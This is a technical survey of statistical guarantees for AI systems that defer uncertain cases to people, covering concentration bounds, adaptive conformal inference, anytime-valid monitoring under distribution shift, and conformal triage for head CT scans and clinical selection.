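| Upper bound (δ = 10%) | 1 error in 100 accepted cases | 48 errors in 222 accepted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 13.2% | 29.8% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 10.5% | 31.6% |
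| Betting | about 6–7%, depending on order | above 30% |
| Exact binomial | 3.8% | about 26% |

Of Kotte's three bounds, only the betting bound certifies the first set at a tolerance of 10%, and only the Hoeffding bound certifies the second set at 30%.

The Bernstein bound is tighter than the Hoeffding bound at strict targets, but the order reverses at loose targets because the Bernstein bound has an extra term. At strict targets, a set can pass only if it has few errors, so its variance is low, and this tightens the Bernstein bound by more than the extra term loosens it. At loose targets, the error rate can be above 20%. The variance is then close to the worst case that Hoeffding assumes, so accounting for it tightens the bound too little to offset the extra term. Kotte shows that the reversal requires a tolerance above 16.9% when there are 88 accepted cases, and above 23% when there are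 600.

The Hoeffding bound certified 51 of the 716 configurations at tolerances up to 20%, the Bernstein bound 72 and the betting bound 80. At a tolerance of 30%, they certified 42, 35 and 41 of the 179 configurations Kotte tested. Whether a configuration was certified depended far more on the task than on the bound. JSON extraction, where the average loss was 3%, accounted for 47 of Hoeffding's 51 certificates and 72 of betting's 80 at tolerances up to 20%. At tolerances of 5% and 10%, no bound certified any configuration for names, questions or classification.

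All three bounds are looser than necessary. Kotte also tried the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which certified 94 configurations. This bound is a standard choice in the *Learn then Test* framework and can handle partial losses too. Kotte kept the other three as the main results because no threshold they certified exceeded its target on the test data. But with a failure allowance of 10%, the absence of failures mostly indicates that the bounds are conservative.

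### When the documents come from somewhere else

None of these guarantees covers distribution shift, a change in the cases that breaks exchangeability. To test its effects, Kotte calibrated on one dataset and deployed on another, at a tolerance of 10%. Name extraction moved from news articles to social media or Wikipedia, and question answering moved from trivia to Google queries. With a fixed threshold, the error rate on accepted cases exceeded the tolerance in 14 of 16 runs. For example, Qwen2.5-7B had an error rate of 46% on the social media posts it accepted, barely better than its 50% on all of them. In the other two runs, the system accepted almost nothing.

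The models' error rates on the new datasets ranged from 40% to 84%, so any valid system would have had to defer at least a third to four fifths of the cases, depending on the dataset. In the main experiment, no threshold for names or questions could be certified at 10% even without a shift. The thresholds in the transfer tests therefore probably had no valid certificate even before the shift, so the 14 failures can't show how often a shift breaks a valid one.

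Kotte also tested milder changes by calibrating on the earlier part of a dataset and deploying on the later part. A fixed threshold missed the target in 15 of 25 configurations, while a threshold that adapted to feedback missed it in one.

### Adaptive conformal inference

The adaptive rule comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. They apply it to prediction sets, which should miss the right answer in a fraction α of cases. The method keeps a working miss rate αₜ and updates it after each case:

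αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.05 points. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the working rate settles only if about one case in ten is a miss.

Gibbs and Candès prove that, for any sequence of data, the share of misses over T cases differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT). At the settings above, this limit is 181/T, so the gap is at most 18.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and one point after 18,100. The proof relies on the fact that when the working rate falls below zero, the set contains every possible answer and can't miss.

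An error rate can be acceptable on average over the long run but too high for part of that time. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose contract requires that, at every moment, at most 5% of a clinical assistant's released answers fail an automatic check. A cluster of failures in the first month breaches this contract, even if the average later falls.

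In a deferring system, the corresponding rule raises the confidence threshold after an accepted error and lowers it otherwise. A deferred case counts as no error, so the rule steers the harm rate (accepted errors as a share of all cases) towards the tolerance α. The error rate among accepted cases therefore tends towards α divided by the automation rate, which is the share of cases accepted. With α at 10%, a system that accepts 40% of cases would end up with an error rate of 25% among those cases.

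Kotte's adaptive rule also exceeded the target error rate in 14 of 16 transfers, at every step size tried. This is weak evidence against the method of Gibbs and Candès, because the printed rule has the opposite sign from theirs. It lowers the threshold after an error, so the system then accepts more cases. It also raises the threshold after each deferral, so a system that defers most cases soon defers all of them. The results fit this pattern. At the main step size, the system accepted at least 90% of cases in eight runs and no cases in two. Even with the sign corrected, the error rate among accepted cases would stay above the target, for the reason given above.

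### Feedback only from accepted cases

No system that ever accepts a case can be guaranteed to keep the observed error rate among accepted cases within α at every moment. The system has to accept a case before the answer is checked, and after an arbitrary shift the first accepted answer might be wrong, which would make the observed rate 100%. Kotte attributes this failure to limited feedback, since the adaptive rule gets feedback on an answer only if the system accepted it. But the argument would also hold if the operator had labels for every earlier case, including the deferred ones, so it doesn't show that limited feedback is the cause.

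When feedback is limited, the operator must accept some low-confidence cases to find out whether they have become easier, which risks real errors. If the threshold rises until the system defers everything, a rule that updates only on accepted cases stops updating.

Some guarantees still hold with limited feedback, but they are weaker. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) proves that an adaptive rule can meet its target on average for any sequence of inputs, even if it receives results only for the options it selected. The rule needs special actions at the extremes of its range. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) targets the error rate on accepted cases itself, over a fixed number of rounds. The method in *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) updates only on selected cases and controls their error rate only in the limit,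 as the length of the run goes to infinity.

### A bound that holds at every moment

An operator who recomputes an ordinary 95% bound every day takes a new risk each day that the bound is wrong. Ville's inequality avoids this problem because it limits the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ, so the operator can check the bound after every case and stop at any time.

Kotte built a monitor on this principle. For each candidate threshold, it tracks the losses of all past cases that scored above the threshold and computes an upper bound on their average risk. These bounds hold at every moment with probability at least 1 − δ, even if the data shift arbitrarily. The system accepts cases that score above the lowest threshold whose bound is within the tolerance, and defers every case if no threshold qualifies.

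On the 16 transfers, the monitor never exceeded the target, but only because it certified no threshold and accepted no cases. It was more useful on the easier JSON records, where Qwen2.5-14B made no errors and the monitor accepted 388 of 600 cases at a tolerance of 10%. It deferred the other 212 because Kotte's formula requires exactly that many error-free cases before a single threshold passes, not because the records were difficult. The exact binomial bound would have needed 22 cases for a single check.

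The monitor's bound also applies to an average over past cases. Suppose a system has accepted 10,000 cases with a 2% error rate, and a shift then raises the rate to 50% for the next 500. The overall error rate is still only 4.3%. An operator has to look at recent cases separately to notice such a change quickly.

Khosravi and Huo also use a betting process for each threshold, but to control the accepted-case error rate. Their guarantee holds at every moment, but it allows the rate to exceed α by a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers. It also assumes that errors become more common as confidence falls and that the safe thresholds stay fairly stable. In *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) define a guarantee for an operator who keeps adding calibration cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold chosen along the way meets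 the tolerance.

### Labelling accepted cases after launch

Kotte's monitor needs the right answer for every case, including the ones the system accepts. Khosravi and Huo get these answers from an automatic verifier, such as a rule that checks dosages, so their guarantee covers only the errors that the verifier can detect. Without a verifier, people would have to check every case, so automation would save no work.

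In most deferring systems, people label the deferred cases as part of their job, but nobody checks the accepted ones. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) studies this setting, in which the learner receives the true label only when it abstains. Labels from deferred cases can't replace labels from accepted ones, because the model was less confident on the deferred cases. Complaints can't replace them either, because they cover only the errors that someone noticed.

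The operator therefore has to label a random sample of accepted cases after launch. This sample represents that period's accepted cases even if they differ from the original calibration set. Suppose a system accepts 10,000 documents a month, and the operator labels 200 of them at random and finds 4 errors. The exact binomial upper bound on that month's error rate is 4.5% at δ = 5%. If all twelve monthly bounds in a year need to hold together, the operator can give each month a twelfth of δ, which raises the bound for the same result to 6.3%. Either bound covers only the month sampled, which has already passed, so the next month needs its own sample.

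*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) lets the operator label the most informative cases more often instead of sampling uniformly, provided every case has a known probability of selection above a fixed minimum. A case selected with probability 5% then counts twenty times, and this weighting keeps the guarantee valid at every moment.

Machine-made labels can reduce the number of human labels needed. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a second model label many cases and use a few human labels to correct its average bias. In one test, they monitored a small question-answering model with one human label and fifteen machine labels per time step. The running average error rate passed the allowed level at step 280, and the alarm came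 at about step 500, after about 3,500 more cases had passed through the system. With human labels alone, the alarm came at step 530.

That delay partly results from what the alarm guarantees. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed this kind of test to ignore harmless changes in the data and to limit false alarms, however often the operator checks. It raises an alarm only when a lower bound on the error rate exceeds the allowed level. If there is no alarm, the error rate may be acceptable, or there may be too little data to tell. An operator who wants evidence that the system is safe needs an upper bound on the error rate that stays below the allowed level.

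### Controllers that act on the bound

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) uses such an upper bound to decide whether the machine may continue. The controller checks unlabelled data for signs of shift, then requests labels for a uniform random sample of recent cases. If the upper bound on the recent error rate is within the tolerance, the model keeps deciding, possibly after a minor correction such as recalibration. If the bound exceeds the tolerance, the controller passes cases to people and schedules retraining or a return to an earlier model. The t-th check is allowed a failure probability of 6δ/(π²t²). These probabilities add up to δ, so all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

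Lamaakal and colleagues tested this on three image streams, with a tolerance of 20% and δ = 5%, and counted the time steps at which the error rate exceeded the tolerance.

| Stream | Alarm only | Controller without the bound | Controller with the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tissue images from several hospitals) | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| DomainNet (photographs, sketches and other styles) | 63 | 11 | 1 |
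| Small photographs with artificial shifts | 52 | 8 | 0 |

Most of the improvement over an alarm came from acting on the warning signs, and the bound removed nearly all the remaining violations. But the reported costs are hard to reconcile with the method. By the published formula, a sample with a 10% error rate needs nearly 880 labels to pass even the first check. At 0.05 units per label, the total cost of 24.6 units on Camelyon17 allows at most 492 labels over the entire stream. The experiment may have used a tighter bound or counted costs differently.

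Labels also arrived 50 steps late, so each bound described cases at least 50 steps old. If a sudden shift isn't detectable in the unlabelled data, the controller can't react to it until the first labels from after the shift arrive.

The basic bound covers the model's errors on all recent cases, accepted or not. To bound the error rate among accepted cases, Lamaakal and colleagues divide an upper bound on the per-case harm rate by a lower bound on the automation rate. If these are 4% and 50%, the error rate among accepted cases is at most 8%. Sampling only from accepted cases would give a bound directly, but there are none to sample once the controller has passed everything to people. The operator can then compare the model's proposed answers with the people's decisions to judge when the machine can safely resume.

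## Head CT triage: how many local cases a hospital needs

A model that detects bleeding on head CT scans often does worse at a new hospital because the patients, scanners and scanning protocols differ from those in its training data. This distribution shift is present from the first day of use. *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2024) leaves the model unchanged and sets new thresholds using labelled scans from that hospital.

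The method sorts patients into three groups. High-risk scans go to the front of the radiologists' queue, and the hospital can begin preparing low-risk patients for discharge. The model makes no prediction for the uncertain group, which it leaves to the radiologists.

The guarantees concern predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of scans labeled high-risk that show an abnormality, and the negative predictive value is the share of scans labeled low-risk that show none. Subtracting each value from 100% gives the accepted-case error rate for the high-risk or low-risk group separately.

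### Setting the two thresholds

The model gives each slice of a scan a probability of abnormality, and a second function combines these probabilities into one score for the whole scan. Scans that score at or above an upper threshold are high-risk, those at or below a lower threshold are low-risk, and the rest are uncertain.

The hospital sets each threshold by fixed-sequence testing with the exact binomial bound. For the upper threshold, it starts high and works down, counting normal scans that reach the threshold as errors. A target positive predictive value of 90% sets the tolerated error rate at 10%. For the lower threshold, it starts with the lowest scores and works up, counting abnormal scans at or below the threshold as errors. If both guarantees must hold together, the hospital assigns half of the failure allowance δ to each search.

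For example, suppose the total δ is 5%, so each search gets 2.5%. If 80 calibration scans reach a threshold and 2 of them are normal, the bound is 8.7% and the threshold passes. If 100 scans reach the next threshold and 5 of them are normal, the bound is 11.3%, so the search stops and the high-risk group keeps the stricter threshold.

Implementers should follow this description rather than the published formulas. The formula for the bound counts correct calls where it should count wrong ones. The formal goal limits the false positive and false negative rates, which are the shares of normal and abnormal scans that the model gets wrong, while the text and results concern predictive values. The difference can be large. With 900 normal and 100 abnormal scans, a false positive rate of 5% means 45 false alarms. If the model also flags 90 of the abnormal scans, the positive predictive value is only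 67% (90 of 135 flagged scans).

### Results at Massachusetts General Hospital

Angelopoulos and colleagues used two collections of consecutive head scans from Massachusetts General Hospital. The larger has 9,122 scans, with labels that a program extracted from radiology reports and a senior neuroradiologist checked. The team used 3,000 of these scans to fit the method and kept the rest for testing. The smaller collection has 827 scans, which a neuroradiologist with over 30 years' experience examined and labelled.

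They compared their method with a rule that Yoon, Pomerantz and colleagues had set by hand at the same hospital (*Incorporating algorithmic uncertainty into a clinical machine deep learning algorithm*, 2023). Under this rule, a scan is high-risk if at least three slices have a probability of 0.9 or more, and low-risk if at most one slice exceeds 0.6. The table shows the results for targets of 90% (positive) and 95% (negative), with three ways of combining the slices.

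| Method | Held-out scans: positive | Negative | Uncertain | Directly labelled scans: positive | Negative | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 90.9% | 94.2% | 3.1% | 100% | 87.3% | 4.2% |
| Logistic regression | 91.4% | 94.7% | 4.8% | 97.9% | 89.3% | 8.2% |
| Simple thresholding | 91.7% | 96.3% | 18.9% | 100% | 94.2% | 23.3% |
| Hand-set rule | 70% | 96% | 14% | 92% | 94% | 17% |

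The hand-set rule shows why the team recalibrates. Its positive predictive value was 92% on one collection and 70% on the other, although both came from the same hospital. With the calibrated methods, it stayed above 90% on both.

The negative predictive value was less reliable. On the held-out scans, both regression methods fell slightly short of the 95% target and also missed targets of 96% and 97%. A binomial bound computed on nearly 3,000 scans should normally leave a margin of about half a percentage point above the target. The paper mentions no separate calibration set, so the same scans may have been used both to fit the regression and to set the thresholds, which could explain the shortfall.

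All three methods missed the target on the directly labelled scans. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the calibration labels, because reports sometimes miss abnormalities that a careful expert finds. The results imply that at least 21% of the directly labelled scans were abnormal, compared with roughly 10% of the others.

Such a difference lowers the negative predictive value even if the model works equally well in both places. Suppose a model puts 98% of normal scans and 40% of abnormal ones in the low-risk group. Its negative predictive value is 95.7% if 10% of scans are abnormal and 90.2% if 21% are. A hospital therefore can't reuse a predictive value from another hospital with a different share of abnormal scans.

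The paper's main result is that conformal triage cut false alarms from 233 to 8, with 14% of scans uncertain. The 233 false alarms were 45% of the scans flagged by a conventional single threshold, and the 8 were 5% of those flagged by conformal triage. So the number of abnormal scans in the high-risk group must also have fallen, from about 285 to about 150. The 14% figure seems to come from the directly labelled scans at a stricter target, where the negative predictive value was only 89.3%.

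### Missed cases when the condition is rare

A rule can have a high negative predictive value and still miss many abnormal scans. In the study by Yoon and colleagues, the rule labeled 729 of 1,000 consecutive scans low-risk. It was correct for 94% of them, but the other 43 were abnormal. The high-risk group contained 94 abnormal scans and the undecided group about 54, so the rule labeled about 23% of all abnormal scans low-risk. Most of the missed scans showed small bleeds without pressure on the surrounding brain.

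If a condition has a prevalence of 2%, a system that marks every scan low-risk has a negative predictive value of 98% and misses every case. A hospital screening for such a condition therefore needs a bound on the missed share, the fraction of abnormal scans that the system puts in the low-risk group. Only abnormal scans count towards the sample size for this bound, and the hospital must label about 50 scans to find one.

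The table gives the minimum for an average guarantee and for a high-probability guarantee with δ = 5%. The high-probability minimum assumes that the system misses none of the abnormal calibration scans.

| Tolerance for the missed share | Average guarantee: abnormal scans | Scans to label at 2% prevalence | High-probability guarantee: abnormal scans | Scans to label at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
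| 10% | 9 | 450 | 29 | 1,450 |
| 5% | 19 | 950 | 59 | 2,950 |
| 1% | 99 | 4,950 | 299 | 14,950 |

These numbers are averages. To have a 95% chance of finding at least 59 abnormal scans, the hospital has to label about 3,600 scans. If the system misses one abnormal scan, a 5% tolerance requires 93 abnormal scans instead of 59, which means labelling about 4,650 scans on average.

Bounding the negative predictive value instead doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. If the low-risk group contains 80% of all scans, a missed share of 5% corresponds to a negative predictive value of 99.875%. Certifying that value takes about 2,400 low-risk scans without an error, which means about 3,000 scans in total.

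Searching the archive for patients with a recorded diagnosis would find abnormal scans much faster. But it would leave out the subtle cases that radiologists missed, which are probably also harder for the model, so the bound would apply only to the more visible cases.

The minimum of 9 events comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*. They calibrate separately on patients with and without the event. With 8 or fewer events and a tolerance of 10%, the conformal cutoff is infinite, so the system can't rule out the event for anyone and sends every patient to review.

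The test used data from 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years. Each random split left 31 patients for calibration, about 7 of whom died, and 77% of splits had too few deaths for a finite cutoff. Of the patients who died, separate calibration released only 1.7% without review, but people had to review 95.6% of all patients. With 61 calibration patients, the cutoff was almost always finite, but people still had to review 85% of patients, so the shortage of deaths only partly explains the high review rate.

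A single cutoff for all patients, applied after adjusting the scores for the local death rate, reduced review to 42.5% but released 39% of the patients who died. Overall coverage hardly changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%, because most patients survived. If π is the prevalence, 90% overall coverage guarantees coverage of only 1 − 0.10/π among patients with the event. That is 56% at the cohort's prevalence of 22.8%, and there is no guarantee at 2%. The formula applies to other hospitals, but the observed rates may not, because the cohort is small and retrospective.

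### How far one calibration set can miss

The average guarantee needs fewer cases because it limits only the average missed share across calibration sets, so an unlucky set can result in a share far above the target. With 9 abnormal scans and a 10% tolerance, the average is 10%, but one hospital in twenty would have a missed share above 28%.

This variation is smaller with 100 calibration cases, but it remains. For prediction sets with a 90% target, the true coverage then follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90.1% and a 5th percentile of about 84.8%, so about one calibration in twenty has an error rate above 15%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* reports that coverage falls below 90% in around 46% of calibrations and below 86% in around 10%.

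Medical images show the same pattern. In *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026), recalibration on 100 labelled images brought the average missed fractions below their targets, but 41% of the individual test splits still exceeded them. Part of that is noise in the test data. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) explains that the calibration set determines the true coverage, and measuring it on a finite test set adds error. A hospital that checks its system on a few dozen scans may therefore get a good result even if the calibration is poor.

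Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, object to how people use the average guarantee in medicine. The average describes a hospital that recalibrates on fresh data before each round of patients, but real hospitals calibrate once or rarely, so the size of their calibration set matters. Clinicians may miss this because the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size.

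One experiment demonstrated the problem by classifying images of colon tissue into nine types, with a coverage target of 90%. With 10 calibration images, coverage fell below 85% for 19% of calibration sets. The Beta distribution predicts this without any images, giving a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. That probability falls to about 11% with 50 cases and below 2% with 200. The experiment therefore confirms known theory, and the objection is to reports that mention only average coverage.

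*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* addresses this with a stricter cutoff, which gives a high-probability guarantee. With 100 cases, guaranteeing at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence moves the cutoff from the 91st smallest score to the 96th. Average coverage rises to about 95%, so the prediction sets are larger and leave more cases undecided. With fewer than 29 cases, even the largest score is too low a cutoff for this guarantee. The method can also describe a system already in use. If the system was calibrated in the usual way on 100 cases, its coverage is at least 84.8% with 95% confidence. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, derives a similar correction for systems that make yes-or-no decisions.

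Kladny and colleagues doubt that guarantees of this kind are useful without very large calibration sets. This seems too pessimistic for moderate tolerances, since 59 cases are enough for 95% coverage with 95% confidence if the hospital accepts large prediction sets. Kladny and colleagues also note that their argument does not generally apply to *Learn then Test*, the framework behind conformal triage. In that framework, a small calibration set makes the uncertain group larger, but the guarantee still holds.

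Smaller hospitals might want to pool their scans instead. *When Average Calibration Fails* (2026) examines this with brain MRI scans from 20 institutions, whose calibration sets ranged from 3 to 255 patients. At the threshold chosen from the pooled data, the upper bound on the risk at one difficult site exceeded the 10% tolerance. Pooling bounds the average risk over all the hospitals' patients, so a hospital with unusual patients still needs its own labeled scans.

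It is not yet known how few local cases are enough. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) suggests testing a workflow that uses about 25 local cases for outlining organs on CT scans, but does not validate it. When outcomes are simply right or wrong, 25 cases are too few to certify a 10% tolerance at δ = 5%, even if none of them contains an error.

### What the labels need

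All these counts assume correct labels. Radiology reports are the cheapest source of labels, but they miss some bleeds. In *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, Kundisch, Hönning and colleagues (2021) ran commercial detection software on 4,946 consecutive emergency head scans from 18 hospitals, and neuroradiologists reviewed every scan on which the software and the report disagreed. The reports had missed 29 of 267 bleeds, or 10.9%. The true figure may be higher, because nobody reviewed the scans that both had classified as normal.

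A hospital that labels its calibration scans from such reports can't verify that its system misses at most 5% of bleeds. If the system missed exactly the bleeds that the reports missed, it would appear to miss none but would actually miss about 11%. The same reports would be adequate for verifying a negative predictive value of 95%, since the 29 bleeds they missed were only 0.6% of all scans. The stricter the target, the more the hospital needs a second expert reading, at least for the low-risk scans. The readers should not see the model's output, because it could influence their labels. The neuroradiologists in the study by Yoon and colleagues read the scans without it.

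Some labels also take time to obtain. A bleed is visible on the day of the scan, but Li and colleagues needed two years of follow-up to know who had died, so they could only label patients from at least two years earlier. Excluding patients who dropped out before the two years were up, along with others whose data were incomplete, reduced the cohort from 211 to 123. If the excluded patients had different risks, the bound doesn't apply to patients like them.

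The sample must represent the scans that the system will receive. Taking consecutive scans prevents anyone from selecting easy ones, but a few weeks of scans may not represent the whole year. A random sample from a longer period avoids this problem. Either kind of sample must include nights and weekends. In the study by Kundisch and colleagues, 25 of the 29 bleeds that reports missed were on scans from outside regular working hours. The sample must also include scans that experts find hard to classify, because the system will receive such scans too.

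The binomial bound assumes independent cases, so the hospital should draw only one scan per patient. The 1,000 scans in the study by Yoon and colleagues came from 857 patients. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) shows how much related cases can distort a certificate. Five models answered the same questions about medical images, and the error tolerance was 20%. Counting every answer as a separate case certified an automation rate of 26.9%, but the error rate on test questions was 20.9%. Counting each question once certified an automation rate of only 6.0%.

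Finally, no calibration scan may come from the model's training data, and each label should serve only one purpose. Li and colleagues divide their patients into three groups, one each for adjusting the scores, setting the cutoffs and measuring the results. Each division leaves fewer cases for computing the bound. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that the best use of a fixed number of labels varies. With 1,000 labelled questions and a single threshold for all five models, using half the labels to retrain the confidence score raised the automation rate from 6.8% to 37.6%. With 500 questions and one model whose score was already good, using every label to set the threshold certified an automation rate of 48.7%, compared with 5.1% after retraining.

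## Acting on some patients and deferring the rest: bounds on average harm

StratCP is a method that uses an existing medical model's output to select patients for whom doctors can act on the model's diagnosis immediately, and defers the others for more tests or expert review. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* (2026) introduced it for models that read retinal photographs and slides of brain tumours. The hospital sets a limit on the error rate, for example that on average at most 5% of the selected patients receive a wrong diagnosis.

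Conformal triage, the method for head scans in the previous section, bounds the error rate for all but a few unlucky calibration sets. StratCP bounds only the average error rate over calibration sets, and it selects from a batch of new patients at once. Its proof extends conformal risk control, a simpler argument about a single new patient.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, bound the average of any loss that can only fall as a system becomes more cautious. In a deferring system, the natural loss is 1 if the machine accepts a case and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. Given n calibration cases and a tolerance α, the operator picks the most permissive threshold for which

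(errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where "errors" counts the calibration cases that are both accepted and wrong. With 999 calibration cases and a tolerance of 2%, the rule allows at most 19 such errors, because (19 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 2%. The probability that the next case is both accepted and wrong is then at most 2%.

The proof considers an operator who also knows the right answer for the next case, and so has 1,000 labelled cases including that one. This operator picks the most permissive threshold that leaves at most 20 accepted errors among them. The choice doesn't depend on the order of the cases. Under exchangeability, the next case is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the probability that it is one of the accepted errors is at most 20/1,000, or 2%.

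The real operator doesn't know the answer for the next case, so counts it as an error. Any threshold with at most 19 errors among the 999 calibration cases has at most 20 among all 1,000, so the real threshold is at least as strict as the imaginary one. Since a stricter threshold can only remove accepted errors, the real operator's risk is also at most 2%.

This is a bound on the per-case harm rate, so if the system accepts half of all cases, the error rate among accepted cases may reach 4%. An operator who wants a 2% error rate among accepted cases at 50% automation could try a per-case tolerance of 1%. But the lower tolerance raises the threshold, which lowers the automation rate, so the operator then needs an even lower tolerance.

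The 2% is also an average over calibration sets. If the cases are independent, scores have no ties and the model makes enough errors to reach the limit of 19, the true harm rate exceeds 2.8% for about one calibration set in twenty. For a guarantee that the rate is at most 2% with at least 95% probability, the exact binomial bound would allow only 12 errors in 999 cases, even for a threshold fixed in advance.

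Angelopoulos and colleagues observed similar variation when they used the method to outline polyps in images of the gut. They set a tolerance of 10% for the missed share of each polyp and calibrated on 1,000 images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it exceeded 10% in many splits.

### Why the loss must fall as the threshold rises

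The last step of the proof fails if a stricter threshold can increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for some losses that rise and fall as the threshold gets stricter, the average loss comes arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the tolerance. If losses vary freely between thresholds, the rule can choose one that looks good only by chance, as can happen when an operator tests many thresholds without a correction.

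The accepted-case error rate has this problem. To hold it to 5%, an operator could assign a loss of 0.95 to each accepted error, −0.05 to each accepted correct answer and 0 to each deferred case, then require the average loss to be at most zero. If raising the threshold causes a correct answer to be deferred, that case's loss increases from −0.05 to 0.

A general repair is to replace each case's loss at a threshold with its worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee then holds, but warn that the method is useful only if the original loss nearly always falls as the threshold gets stricter. Here, the repair would raise the loss of every accepted right answer to 0, leaving no negative losses to offset errors. Because the rule always adds one extra error, the system would have to defer everything, even if every answer it accepted were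 right.

### Switching to a safe fallback

The loss can also rise if the deferred cases go to a person or system that makes mistakes. In *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this problem for an operator who already has a decision rule and wants to change as few of its decisions as possible. Their method estimates how much each case would benefit from switching to a fallback action, then switches the cases with the largest estimated benefits. It sets the cutoff with the same (errors + 1)/(n + 1) rule, where an error is any decision whose loss reaches a level the operator considers unacceptable.

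If the fallback never causes an error, each additional switch can only remove errors. Conformal risk control then keeps the average error rate within the tolerance, assuming only exchangeability. If the fallback can cause errors, a switch may replace a good decision with a bad one. Joshi and colleagues prove that the average error rate is then at most the tolerance plus a constant times log n/n. Their proof requires that cases are independent, that the fallback's own error rate is below the tolerance, and that switching helps on average at every level of estimated benefit. The constant depends on the unknown distribution of the data, so an operator can't calculate the bound.

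Both situations were tested on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four possible actions. Leaving pneumonia untreated had a loss of 10, and giving antibiotics to a healthy patient had a loss of 8. Additional testing never had a loss above 6, so it was a safe fallback when only losses of 7 or more counted as errors. The existing rule had an error rate of 4%. To reach a tolerance of 2%, the method switched 6% of patients to additional testing, and the average loss rose from 0.53 to 0.63. Testing everyone would have raised it to 3.42.

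Whether an action counts as safe depends on the loss limit the operator sets. Testing a healthy patient had a loss of 6, and when losses of 4 or more counted as errors, no action was safe. The method then switched to whichever action seemed least likely to cause an error. It lowered the error rate from 18% to the target of 10% by switching 9% of patients. Choosing patients at random would have required switching 22%. A result this close to the target is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the theorem's conditions hold elsewhere.

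In most deferring systems the fallback is a person, so exact safety is an assumption about that person's decisions.

### Selecting from a batch of patients

A bound on the per-case harm rate is too weak for StratCP's purpose, because nearly all the permitted errors may fall on the few patients selected for action. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, show this with a search for drugs against HIV, in which only 3% of the molecules were active. They used conformal prediction sets with 90% coverage and selected every molecule whose set contained only "active". About 80% of the selected molecules were inactive. The other sets contained both answers and so were never wrong, which meant that all of the permitted 10% error could occur among the roughly one in ten molecules selected. Even at 99% coverage, more than 35% of the selected molecules were inactive.

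Jin and Candès therefore control the false discovery rate, which is the expected fraction of selected cases in a new batch that were selected wrongly. The fraction is zero if the system selects nobody. The expectation averages over both the calibration set and the batch.

The method first gives each new case a conformal p-value, which Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, write as

p = (1 + W)/(n + 1),

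where W is the number of calibration cases that the model got wrong with at least as much confidence as it has in the new case. A small p-value means that the model was rarely wrong when it was this confident. The probability that a new case is wrong and also has a p-value of t or less is at most t. Accepting every case with a p-value of at most α is the same rule as conformal risk control.

To control the false discovery rate, the method applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way of handling many tests at once. The procedure sorts the m new cases by p-value and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m. It then selects the k cases with the smallest p-values.

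Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration patients, five new patients and a budget of 10%.

| New patient | Wrong calibration patients with at least this confidence | p-value | Limit (10% × rank/5) | Estimated wrong share if selection stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 5.0% |
| B | 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 7.5% |
| C | 6 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 11.7% |
| D | 7 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 10.0% |
| E | 19 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 20.0% |

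The last column shows the reason for the limits. If the cutoff is at patient D, each new patient has roughly an 8% chance of being both selected and wrong, so the hospital should expect about 0.4 wrong selections among five patients, which is 10% of the four selected. D is the last patient whose p-value is within its limit, so the hospital selects A, B, C and D, even though C's p-value is above its limit.

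Whether one patient is selected can therefore depend on the others. If D had been a harder case with a p-value of 0.30, the last patient within the limit would have been B, and the hospital would have deferred C even though C's scan was the same. To explain a decision about C afterwards, the hospital needs a record of the whole batch.

### How batch size and calibration size matter

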